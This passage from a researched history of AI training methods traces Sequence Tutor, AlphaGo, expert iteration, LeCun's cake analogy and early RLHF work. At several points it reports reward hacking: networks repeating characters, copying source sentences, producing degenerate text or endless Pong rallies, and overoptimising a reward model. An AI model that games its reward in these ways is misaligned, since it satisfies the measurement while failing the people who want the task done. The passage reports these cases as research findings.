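The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost zero, and the share that belonged to a motif rose from 5.9% to around 70% or more. Listeners gave 192 ratings and clearly preferred the new melodies. The team also trained a version on the music rules alone, without the penalty. It started from the same pretrained weights but lost everything it had learned from the songs, judging by the average probability the frozen copy gave its notes. That probability was about 0.026, the same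 as for notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions.

A second experiment, on molecules encoded as strings of characters, went less well. The share of valid molecules rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%. The network also exploited the reward, for example by writing the letter N repeatedly, and the team had to add penalties. Even with the penalties, it tended to write simpler molecules, and their average score for resemblance to drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

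Jaques and colleagues suggested that rewards could correct faults that a network picks up from its data, including social biases in language models. This is closer to what developers now do with pretrained language models than anything in the translation papers. OpenAI later used the same kind of drift penalty when the rewards came from human preferences. Sequence Tutor learned from data first and from reward second, but it was very small, and Jaques and colleagues did not say that language models in general would learn this way.

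### AlphaGo, and why AlphaGo Zero seemed to refute it

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, made the combination famous. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. On games it had not seen, it predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best previous system. The team then trained a copy of the network by having it play against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong search program, whereas the best earlier network trained only to imitate humans won 11%.

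DeepMind also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on games that the improved copy played against itself. The full program combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. The search worked better when the original imitation network, rather than the improved copy, proposed the moves. Silver and colleagues supposed that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while the reward-trained network concentrates on a single best one. The reward-trained network therefore contributed to the final program only through the value network. Their article ended with the hope that combining search with neural networks would work on other seemingly intractable problems.

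In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it started from random play, given only the rules, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". On this reading, human data helped a system learn but also limited how good it could become. In a more direct comparison, Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method and type of network but started from human games, although it also had hand-designed inputs that Zero lacked.

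Han and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the human games in an experiment on a 9×9 board. They trained their human-trained agent under a drift penalty like Sequence Tutor's, because developers often use one with language models. The agent that had learned from reward alone won 66% of its games when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was five times as strong. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both agents could reach the same play. So their result is better evidence that the penalty harms play than that starting from human games does.

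The case against human data doesn't carry over to language, partly because a network that writes random words almost never earns a reward. Language also lacks rules like those of Go, which contain everything needed to work out good moves. Self-play alone could not teach a network which river runs through Vienna or what people mean by "river". It has to learn such things from people's records or from the world.

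A weaker version of the argument holds for language. Training on human-written solutions to a task may make later reward training less effective, even if pretraining on human text is indispensable. Han and colleagues gave a pretrained model, Qwen 1.5B, multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 89% to 93% after training on reward alone, but fell to 80% when it learned to imitate correct answers before the reward stage. The imitating model had learned to answer immediately, so it wrote out no intermediate steps for the reward to improve. This was a small model on a single artificial task, but DeepSeek found something similar with R1-Zero, which kept pretraining and skipped human-written reasoning.

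### Rewards that a program could check

Winning at Go is a checkable reward, since a program can compute it from the final board. AlphaGo Zero used that reward differently from its predecessor. Instead of making winning moves more likely through a policy gradient, its network learned to imitate the moves that its own search had chosen. Three researchers at University College London developed the same idea independently for the board game Hex. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration, and compared it to a student whose intuition improves through careful analysis. One round has four steps:

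1. A fast network, the apprentice, plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from them.
2. In each position, a slow search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to reproduce those proportions without searching.
4. The new apprentice's preferences go back into the search and steer it towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

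The fourth step brought a large improvement. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without guidance, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After repeated rounds, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program, at an equal number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. The match used a small board, and a newer version of MoHex that the team could not obtain was considerably stronger. AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training.

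Anthony and colleagues thought the method might suit many sequential decision problems, including robot control. But it needs a way to find better answers than the network gives, which search could provide in Hex by simulating the game exactly. Their program used no human games, so it is not an example of the hybrid path. However, they call imitation followed by reinforcement learning "a common approach" when no sufficiently strong expert is available to copy, which is evidence that specialists considered that order normal practice for a single task by 2017.

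Mathematics gave language models rewards that a program could check. In September 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published GPT-f, a system that writes proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a small program can verify every step. Sutskever had also co-authored the AlphaGo paper. Polu and Sutskever pretrained networks on web text, then on mathematical papers, code and forum posts, and finally trained them on existing Metamath proofs. The model then searched for proofs itself, and the checker verified which attempts succeeded. From these results, the model learned to predict which intermediate statements would lead to a finished proof, so that later searches could focus on them.

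GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system, and the maintainers of the Metamath library accepted some of its shorter proofs. Polu and Sutskever found that pretraining helped, that mathematical text helped more than general web text, and that larger models did better. They also suggested that the system could keep improving by training on the proofs it found. This is expert iteration applied to a pretrained language model, a specific and largely correct idea in 2020. The idea falls short of the checkable reward claim because GPT-f reasoned in formal symbols instead of words, and because the paper was about theorem proving and did not suggest that rewards would extend to most other work.

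OpenAI came closer in October 2021. Karl Cobbe and colleagues collected about 8,500 school mathematics problems and hired people to write solutions in ordinary language. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family on these solutions. The fine-tuned model then generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. To solve a new problem, the first model generated 100 attempts and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

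A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI's best system solved 55% of the problems on a test where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 averaged 60%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results without verifiers and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80%. They therefore saw that larger models alone would be a very inefficient way to get reliable reasoning.

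"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) used almost every part of a reasoning model, including a pretrained network, solutions in words and a program that checked the answer. But the program's labels trained only the verifier, which chose among the attempts, and not the network that wrote them. One reason for caution in training that network on the labels was that a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the program would still label it correct. Even so, training the network on its own correct solutions would have been a small change. A forecaster who described that change at the end of 2021 would have earned some credit, but less than one who had described it before GPT-f.

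Two systems from just after the cut-off went further. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method that repeatedly had a language model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. In June 2022, OpenAI published Video PreTraining, which trained a network to play Minecraft by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe.

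### Schmidhuber's controller and predictive model

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, proposed a far more general design than any of these systems. His *On Learning to Think*, from November 2015, describes two neural networks, a model and a controller. The model learns to predict everything the system has sensed and done, including its past rewards, while the controller learns from reward how to act. In his earlier designs, dating back to 1990, the controller used the model mainly to simulate the future step by step. In the 2015 design, the controller can send the model any signals and read the response, and it learns from reward which queries are useful.

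Schmidhuber justified this design with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the model has already learned something relevant to a new task, the controller needs only a short program to extract it, and a short program is easier to find than a complete solution. If the model has learned nothing relevant, the controller can learn to ignore the model. This is a good general explanation of why prediction should come before reward, and it goes beyond the argument of Ranzato and colleagues that an untrained network would never receive any reward. Schmidhuber meant the system to learn an endless sequence of tasks, some set by users and some invented by the system.

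The paper contained no experiments. The best-known related test is *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Schmidhuber. Their predictive networks learned from 10,000 random attempts at a car-racing game. A controller with only 867 parameters then learned to drive through an evolutionary method that kept the best-scoring variants. It averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game. But the controller only read the model's internal state and did not learn to query the model.

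Schmidhuber's *One Big Net For Everything*, also from 2018, merges the two networks into one, called ONE, which learns both to predict and to act. When a new task comes up, a copy of ONE learns it by trial and reward and may forget other skills. ONE then trains on recordings of the copy performing the new skill and on recordings of older skills, while also learning to predict better from all its past experience. This step is very similar to the now common practice of training a model on another model's successful outputs.

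In early 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, Schmidhuber wrote on X that it used elements of his "2015 reinforcement learning prompt engineer" and of the 2018 version, which merged the two networks into one. The label is modern, but it fits the 2015 controller reasonably well. The controller learns from reward what to ask a predictive model, roughly as a person tries out prompts on a chatbot. The label fits R1 less well, because R1 has no separate controller. DeepSeek applied the reward to the network that had learned to predict. The order claim requires this step, which the 2015 design lacks.

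The 2018 paper is a stronger candidate because it uses one network for both jobs. But that network alternates between prediction and reward training throughout its life, and it learns mainly from recordings of its own experience. R1 first learned from a huge body of text written by people, which gave it most of its knowledge. Schmidhuber's controller also exchanges numerical signals with the model, whereas R1 writes its reasoning in words. So the 2018 paper earns partial credit for order, and both papers earn full credit for breadth. Neither describes rewards from human judgements, says how much computing the reward stage would take, or predicts that this design would overtake its rivals by a given date.

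His strongest claim is to have explained early, and in general terms, how a system trained by reward could draw on a predictive model's knowledge. Calling R1 an application of that work goes further than the texts support. The resemblance also doesn't show that DeepSeek's engineers used his papers, because by 2025 they could have learned to combine pretraining with reward from working systems built over the previous decade.

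## LeCun's cake and the argument from information

Schmidhuber's case for prediction relied on the length of computer programs. A little over two months after his 2015 paper, Yann LeCun made a simpler case by counting bits and illustrated it with a cake. LeCun, a French computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, then directed Facebook's AI research laboratory. Readers can easily mistake the cake for a description of how today's language models are trained.

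### The cake and its revisions

On 4 February 2016 LeCun gave his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in Paris. In his slides, *L'apprentissage Profond*, he compared three types of learning by how much the machine has to predict:

| Type of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | One number, "once in a while" | A few bits for some samples |
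| Supervised | Icing | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Unsupervised | Cake | Any part of its input from any part it has observed, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits per sample |

Supervised learning here means learning from examples that people have labelled, and unsupervised learning is the older name for self-supervised learning. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

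In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a post on the technology site Slashdot claimed that true AI would need no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. "If intelligence was a cake, unsupervised learning would be the cake," he wrote, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He added that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, so he had no working method to offer.

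LeCun mentioned in the same post that he had said this before, and the February slides show that he had. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the analogy to the NIPS conference in December 2016, ten months too late. Synced also reports that LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2019. But he had already used "self-supervised" in August 2018, in the slides for *Deep Learning* (2018), a talk at Cargèse in Corsica.

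The new name changed little, because, as LeCun remarked in the 2018 slides, many people mean this kind of prediction when they talk about unsupervised learning. Two smaller edits matter more. LeCun's January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, changed the cherry to "pure" reinforcement learning, which limited the criticism to systems that learn from reward alone. In 2016 the quantities described how much the machine must predict, but by 2018 they described how much information it receives. The later wording suits the argument better, because a network learns from the feedback on its guesses.

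By 2019 LeCun had also connected the cake with scale. Synced reports that he told the San Francisco audience that the future was self-supervised learning with "massive amounts of data and very large networks". In his paper for the same conference, *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), he wrote that researchers increasingly relied on such methods, and that larger networks did even better with them. He described well where pretraining was heading, more than a year before GPT-3.

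### The argument, premise by premise

The slides give the argument in fragments. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A network with billions of parameters needs a great deal of information to set them.
2. The information in a training example depends on what the network has to predict.
3. A reward supplies a few bits, a label 10 to 10,000, and the prediction of part of the input millions.
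4. People can't label enough examples, and machines can't make enough trials, to close that gap.
5. Most of what a large network learns must therefore come from predicting its input.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network has a billion parameters and needs one bit of information to set each one. At one bit per trial, reinforcement learning would take a billion trials. At 10 bits per label, people would have to label 100 million images. At a million bits per clip, 1,000 video clips would be enough.

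In 2018 LeCun cited tests on 57 Atari games as evidence that reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Most methods needed over 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play, to match human players, and the best needed 83 hours. He noted that a computer can run a game faster than real time on many machines at once, but nobody can speed up the real world. That limit is a serious problem for robots but matters much less for language models, because their trials consist of writing text, and thousands of copies can write at the same time.

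For the amount of information that a large network needs, LeCun quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had made the argument in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2014, and *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), a later copy, includes it in a list of beliefs about the brain that had shaped his work. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections whose strength changes as we learn, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. Dividing one by the other gives

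10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵

so each second of life would have to supply about 100,000 constraints. Hinton thought that only the senses, including the sense of the body's own position, could supply so many. A parent who named one object every second, from a vocabulary of 30,000 words, would supply about 15 bits. LeCun's own estimate in the Paris lecture was 10¹⁵ synapses, which would raise the requirement to a million constraints per second.

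Graves and Ranzato (2018), in *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, put numbers on the gap between labels and inputs. Ranzato had led the work on MIXER, and Alex Graves, a researcher at DeepMind, gave this part of their tutorial. His example was ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. At a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 8 bits per colour, the totals are:

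labels: 1.28 million × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 12.8 million bits

pixels: 1.28 million × 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 ≈ 500 billion bits

The pixels hold about 39,000 times as many bits as the labels, which supports LeCun's ranking. But the example weakens Hinton's version of the argument. Graves noted that a large image network had about 30 million weights, more than two for every bit in the labels. Networks like this still learned from the labels to recognise photographs they had never seen. A network can therefore learn a useful skill without a separate constraint on every parameter. Hinton claimed only that his arithmetic "motivates the idea" of a lot of unsupervised learning, and it can't support much more than that.

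### Raw bits and useful bits

The illustration with a billion parameters led to an absurd result, since nobody could teach a network how the world works from 1,000 short clips. It treated every bit as equally useful. LeCun knew this was a mistake, and wrote "But these are unreliable bits!" next to the "millions of bits" on one of his 2017 slides.

Graves explained why. A network that predicts pixels improves its score mostly by getting textures and edges right, because these account for nearly all the bits. The category of a photograph accounts for only about 10 of its 393,216 bits. If a network that generates photographs is given the category first, it produces very different pictures, but its average prediction score hardly changes. So training does very little to make the network represent that a picture shows a dog, which is what a person would care about most.

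Video poses a further difficulty because many things could happen next, and a network that minimises squared error predicts their average, which looks blurry. LeCun returned to this problem in many talks, and it was the main reason he said nobody could make the cake.

Text turned out to be an easier place to start, even though it holds far fewer raw bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a passage of 1,000 tokens carries at most 15,600. That is slightly above the top of LeCun's range for labels and far below the millions he gave for unsupervised learning. But a person chose each word, so a larger share of the bits in text concerns facts, intentions and reasoning than in an image. Text was also plentiful. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which hold at most 4.7 trillion bits, or about 27 per parameter.

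LeCun discussed the difference between predicting text and predicting video in *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from after Facebook became Meta in October 2021. He said a network can give a probability to each of about 100,000 words, but nobody knew how to do the same for all the ways a video might continue. He also called pretraining on text "incredibly successful". He had been right that prediction would supply most of the information, but he had looked for the breakthrough mainly in video.

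### What a few bits of reward can do

Graves also noted that a network trained on prediction may learn a great deal about its data without anyone knowing how to use that knowledge. Reward helps with this, and it can do so with few bits. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If a pretrained network already has many ways of attacking a problem, including a good one, the reward only has to identify the good one, not teach the network English or arithmetic. Real rewards are never this well chosen, and developers need far more than twenty, but the number depends on how much the network already knows.

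The information in each reward depends on the network too. If an answer is correct with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

DeepSeek's pretrained model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so a reward on problems of that difficulty carried about 0.6 bits at the start of reinforcement learning. For an untrained network that finds the right answer once in 10⁴⁷ tries, a reward carries about 10⁻⁴⁵ bits. Pretraining therefore determines how much a model can learn from a single reward. This is a better reason to pretrain first than LeCun's own count, in which a reward carries "a few bits" regardless of what the network knows.

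InstructGPT illustrates how far a small amount of human feedback can go. Ranking nine answers from best to worst takes log₂ 9!, or about 18.5 bits. Even if OpenAI's contractors had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have held only about 610,000 bits, a twentieth of the information in the ImageNet labels. The answers the contractors wrote held more information than the rankings. Together, the rankings and written answers were enough to make people prefer a network less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3 itself.

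LeCun's cake also doesn't show how much compute each stage needs. He counted bits per sample, but compute depends on the number of samples and how much compute it takes to produce each one. If rewards hold little information, a developer who relies on them will need a lot of them, so the reward stage could use a lot of compute. For DeepSeek-R1, Erdil estimated that reinforcement learning used 2 trillion tokens. If answers averaged 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, there were 400 million answers and at most 400 million bits of reward. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each of those tokens carried only one bit, pretraining supplied 37,000 times as much information as the rewards, yet by Erdil's estimate it used only about five times as much compute.

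Ord's complaint about the inefficiency of reinforcement learning is a more recent form of the cake argument.

### A cake with many cherries

According to Synced, DeepMind researchers answered LeCun's slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Graves made the same reply on a slide titled "Sparse Rewards? More Cherries!" His example was UNREAL, a DeepMind agent from 2016 that learned from its game score and from extra rewards for changing the pixels in different parts of the screen. The same network also had to predict the next reward from three recent frames.

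Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, showed the DeepMind picture in his keynote at NIPS in December 2017 and joked that he preferred "a cake with a lot of cherries". He supported this preference with hindsight experience replay, a method he had helped develop. In *Reducing Data Needs for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, he described it as a way to learn from attempts that would normally earn no reward.

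*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains the idea with a toy problem. An agent sees a row of n bits and a target row, and each action flips one bit. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion possible rows, so an ordinary agent never gets any reward except −1 and learns nothing. The new method stores each failed attempt and replays it as if the target had been the row the agent actually reached. If the agent was aiming for 1011 and ended at 0010, the replay treats the attempt as a success at reaching 0010. At least half of the replayed attempts then contain a reward other than −1. Packt Hub, in its account of the keynote, reports that the method did very well on robot tasks such as pushing, sliding and picking up objects.

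The method lets an agent learn much more from each attempt, but it doesn't refute LeCun. Abbeel accepted that reward alone carries too little signal, and the extra rewards come from observing where the agent ended up, which a predictive network also learns from. The method also needs tasks in which any result could have been the goal. This makes it hard to use in mathematics, because usually nobody knows which other problem a wrong answer would solve.

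The picture of many cherries fits reasoning models better than LeCun's single cherry in one respect, because their developers kept the pretrained network and gave it an enormous number of rewards. But Abbeel and the DeepMind researchers were thinking of robots and game-playing agents and wanted more signal from each attempt, while DeepSeek got more signal mostly by having its model make more attempts.

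### The machine LeCun had in mind

LeCun did not propose to finish the cake by rewarding the predictive network. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun divided an AI system into separate modules that choose an action by planning:

1. The system estimates the state of the world from what it perceives.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which has learned by prediction, simulates the result.
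4. A critic estimates the long-term cost of that result.
5. The system adjusts the actions to reduce the cost.

LeCun defined reasoning as prediction plus planning, and credited Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna system with the idea of trying things in your head before acting. A reasoning model also considers possibilities before it answers, but it does so by writing text, without a separate simulator or critic.

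The hard part was the world model. LeCun thought generative adversarial networks were "extremely promising" for it. In this method, one network predicts the next frames of a video, a second learns to distinguish the predictions from real footage, and the first learns to fool the second. This pushes the first network to predict one plausible future instead of a blurred average. LeCun admitted that researchers were "far from a complete solution". Developers of language models didn't need one, because next-token prediction already handles uncertainty by giving every token a probability.

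LeCun's plan for the system's goals was closer to what happened. The system's objective would have two parts, an unchangeable, hardwired safeguard and a trainable part that estimates what its human trainers value. The trainable part would learn to distinguish the trainers' actions from the system's, while the system learned to act in ways that minimize the objective. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what people want from what they do. Modern reward models learn from people's judgements instead.

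LeCun had come nearer to this in the Paris lecture a year earlier. He wanted to build machines with a drive to "crave positive feedback from trusted human trainers", who would judge a machine's behaviour and reward it for making the people around it happy and comfortable. But he was describing future intelligent machines in general, and he spent only one slide on the idea and gave no training procedure.

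Two ideas in the Cargèse slides also resemble later practice. LeCun suggested that the actor should learn to imitate the best action sequences found by planning, so that it could eventually act without planning. This is close to expert iteration. He also reported dialogue experiments by Jason Weston and colleagues, in which a network that learned by predicting a teacher's reply, such as "No, that's incorrect," did better than one that learned from numerical rewards. The result fits the argument from information, since a sentence of feedback contains more bits than a number.

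LeCun therefore gave early and influential support to the order claim, and part of his reason has held up, since prediction does supply far more information than reward. Under the strict definition he gets only partial credit, because his design had separate modules for predicting and acting. His slide about trusted trainers also gets him partial credit for the human reward claim. He described no checkable rewards for reasoning in words, and nothing in the slides suggests that the reward stage would grow to rival pretraining. The closest he came to giving a date was 2045, with a question mark, for computers that match the brain's processing power, and he warned on the next slide that computing power "is not the whole story".

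LeCun's expectations for language were modest. In 2018 he thought existing methods could produce "useful but stupid chatbots", but not yet smart ones. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, from around the time OpenAI made InstructGPT a product, he said developers fed a pretrained language model's internal representations into something "that you train supervised or whatever". He did not mention reward in that description. He thought learning to fill in blanks was the best available approach, but he couldn't say whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only to the intelligence of a cat.

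LeCun has since become firmer and now rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. This is consistent with his 2016 lecture, in which he wanted machines to learn common sense by observing the physical world. It also means he can't fairly claim to have forecast the success of language models trained with reinforcement learning. His objection to language models has no deadline, so no one can yet judge whether it is right.

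## Reward learned from human judgements, 2017 to 2021

LeCun wanted trusted people to reward machines for good behaviour, but he never worked out how to train a machine that way. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, and by September 2021 OpenAI had used it on GPT-3. InstructGPT and ChatGPT came directly out of this work. However, the first experiments did not involve language, and the researchers wrote mostly about how to make AI systems do what people want, and much less about which systems would become the most capable.

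### The recipe

Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, far more than anybody could judge by hand, so in RLHF people judge a small sample and the reward model stands in for them on the rest. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. The network writes several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the best one.
2. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, so that the numbers predict people's choices.
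3. Reinforcement learning trains the network to write answers with high numbers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained network.
4. People compare answers from the improved network, and the cycle starts again.

In the second step, suppose that a person compares answers A and B, and the reward model gives them the numbers r(A) and r(B). The probability that the person prefers A is then

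P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person would prefer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. They took the formula from a 1952 statistical model and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible, much as pretraining does with the next token.

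For the third step, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The network in training assigns y the probability π(y|x), a frozen copy of the pretrained network assigns it ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the answer loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points. This is the drift penalty from Sequence Tutor, with β in place of c.

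The penalty mainly stops the network from exploiting the reward model. People have compared only answers that resemble the pretrained network's writing, so the reward model's scores are unreliable for very different text. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning will find any strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also keeps the network from giving the same answer every time. Ziegler and colleagues left it out in one test, in which they rewarded a network for positive sentiment, and the network produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

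### Robots and Atari games, without pretraining

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on agents that started from random weights. Contractors read a description of a task, then watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. Researchers had been training machines on human ratings and rankings for years, but on much simpler problems. The 2017 team claimed only to have reduced the human oversight required enough to make the approach practical for deep neural networks.

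On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched others that had learned from the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Q*bert the agent that learned from human judgements never got past the first level. The labels for one game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which people could recognise but had no formula for rewarding, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

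When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced endless rallies. The reward model hadn't been trained on such rallies, so it couldn't give them a lower reward.

Comparisons also give an untrained agent something to learn from before its first success, because a person can say which of two failures is less bad. In the racing game Enduro, random play rarely passes another car, but contractors favoured any progress towards passing one. The agent that learned from their judgements beat the one that learned from the score. This wouldn't work for a language model trained from scratch, because nobody could choose between two equally meaningless strings of random words.

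The 2017 paper therefore meets the human reward claim but not the order claim. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Borja Ibarz and colleagues added a data stage in 2018 by training Atari agents on both demonstrations and comparisons. But the demonstrations were of the game the agent had to play, so this stage resembled AlphaGo's training on human games more than pretraining on a broad body of unlabelled data.

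### GPT-2 and the first pretrained language model

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought pretraining on a broad body of text into this line of work, aiming to "combine the pretraining advances in natural language processing with human preference learning". They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages, to initialise both the network that wrote the text and the reward model. The reward model therefore had learned a lot about English before it was trained on any human judgements.

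In two tasks concerning style, the network had to continue a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid description, and contractors chose the best of four continuations. Contractors preferred the network trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices didn't improve the results.

Summarising took many more judgements and went less well. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 judgements for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors preferred the network's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the network had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Contractors slightly preferred the output of a simple program that copied the first three sentences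 of each text to the network's summaries.

The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is much quicker than checking facts. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better. Even when judging cheerfulness, they agreed with the contractors' choice among four options only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the network had learned what the contractors rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

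A programming error showed the same thing more vividly. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the network learned to write fluent text that the contractors would have strongly disliked. The researchers were asleep as this happened, and by morning the network was writing only sexually explicit text, which the contractors had been told to rate very low.

Despite these problems, this paper meets both the order claim and the human reward claim, more than two years before InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues cite other groups that had used human judgements as rewards for translation and dialogue, and a team led by Florian Böhm trained a summariser on human ratings at about the same time. So by the end of 2019, a well-informed observer would already have given some probability to language models learning this way.

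### Summaries, books and web searches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with the copying problem by managing the contractors more closely. They trained the contractors with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously. Contractors then agreed with the researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

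The team used models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained each one to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to about 65,000 comparisons. Contractors preferred the smaller model's summaries to the original human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Longer summaries explained part of the gain, but with length held constant, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarized news articles well, although the team had trained them to summarize only Reddit posts.

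One experiment helps explain why the reward stage stayed small for several years. Stiennon and colleagues trained several networks against one reward model, weakening the penalty to optimise more strongly for reward. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. A developer who relies on human judgements can't just add compute, because past a certain point the network scores higher on the reward model but does the task worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons raise that point, but they require more compute and human labour. The team already listed the resources it used as a limitation, with 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning of one model and thousands of hours of human labour.

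In 2021 OpenAI moved to tasks that people find hard to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to summarise whole novels, but a contractor would have had to read a novel before comparing two summaries of it. The team estimated that this would make each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. Instead, a program cut the book into passages, GPT-3 summarised each passage, and the same model then summarised groups of summaries until one was left. Contractors judged only one short step at a time. The reward stage used comparisons from every level of the process.

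About 5% of the full-size model's book summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many others left out important events or missed the broader context. On smaller sections of books, reinforcement learning improved more with scale than imitation did. OpenAI was using reward to train one of the largest pretrained networks in existence, though still on a single kind of task.

*WebGPT* (December 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons of answers. The strongest version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time. So even at OpenAI, reinforcement learning had not yet proved to be the best way to use a reward model.

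### Forecasting capable systems, or steering them

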